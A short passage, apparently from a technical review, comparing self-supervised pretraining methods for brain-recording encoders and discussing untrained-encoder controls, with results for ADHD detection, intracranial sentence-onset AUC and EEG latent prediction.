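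| Self-distillation | Gijsen and colleagues | Earlier models, correlations between regions | Yes, frozen |
| Contrastive loss plus inpainting | Li and colleagues | Contrastive methods, supervised training | No |

The lack of a frozen, untrained encoder as a control matters more for region masks than for the lens or inpainting. For the lens and inpainting, the question is whether the change improves on the same method without it. In the region-mask experiments, an untrained encoder might detect ADHD nearly as well as the pretrained ones, which all scored between 63% and 68%.

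In the intracranial study, pretraining with parcel labels raised the AUC for sentence onsets from 0.683 to 0.862, far more than any choice of mask did. In Brain-Semantoks, grouping regions into networks improved probes on untrained encoders by up to 12%, so part of the advantage over single-region tokens comes from the architecture. In Maye-Lasserre and colleagues' EEG comparison, latent prediction clearly beat an untrained encoder, but pretraining on phase-scrambled recordings gave almost the same gain.
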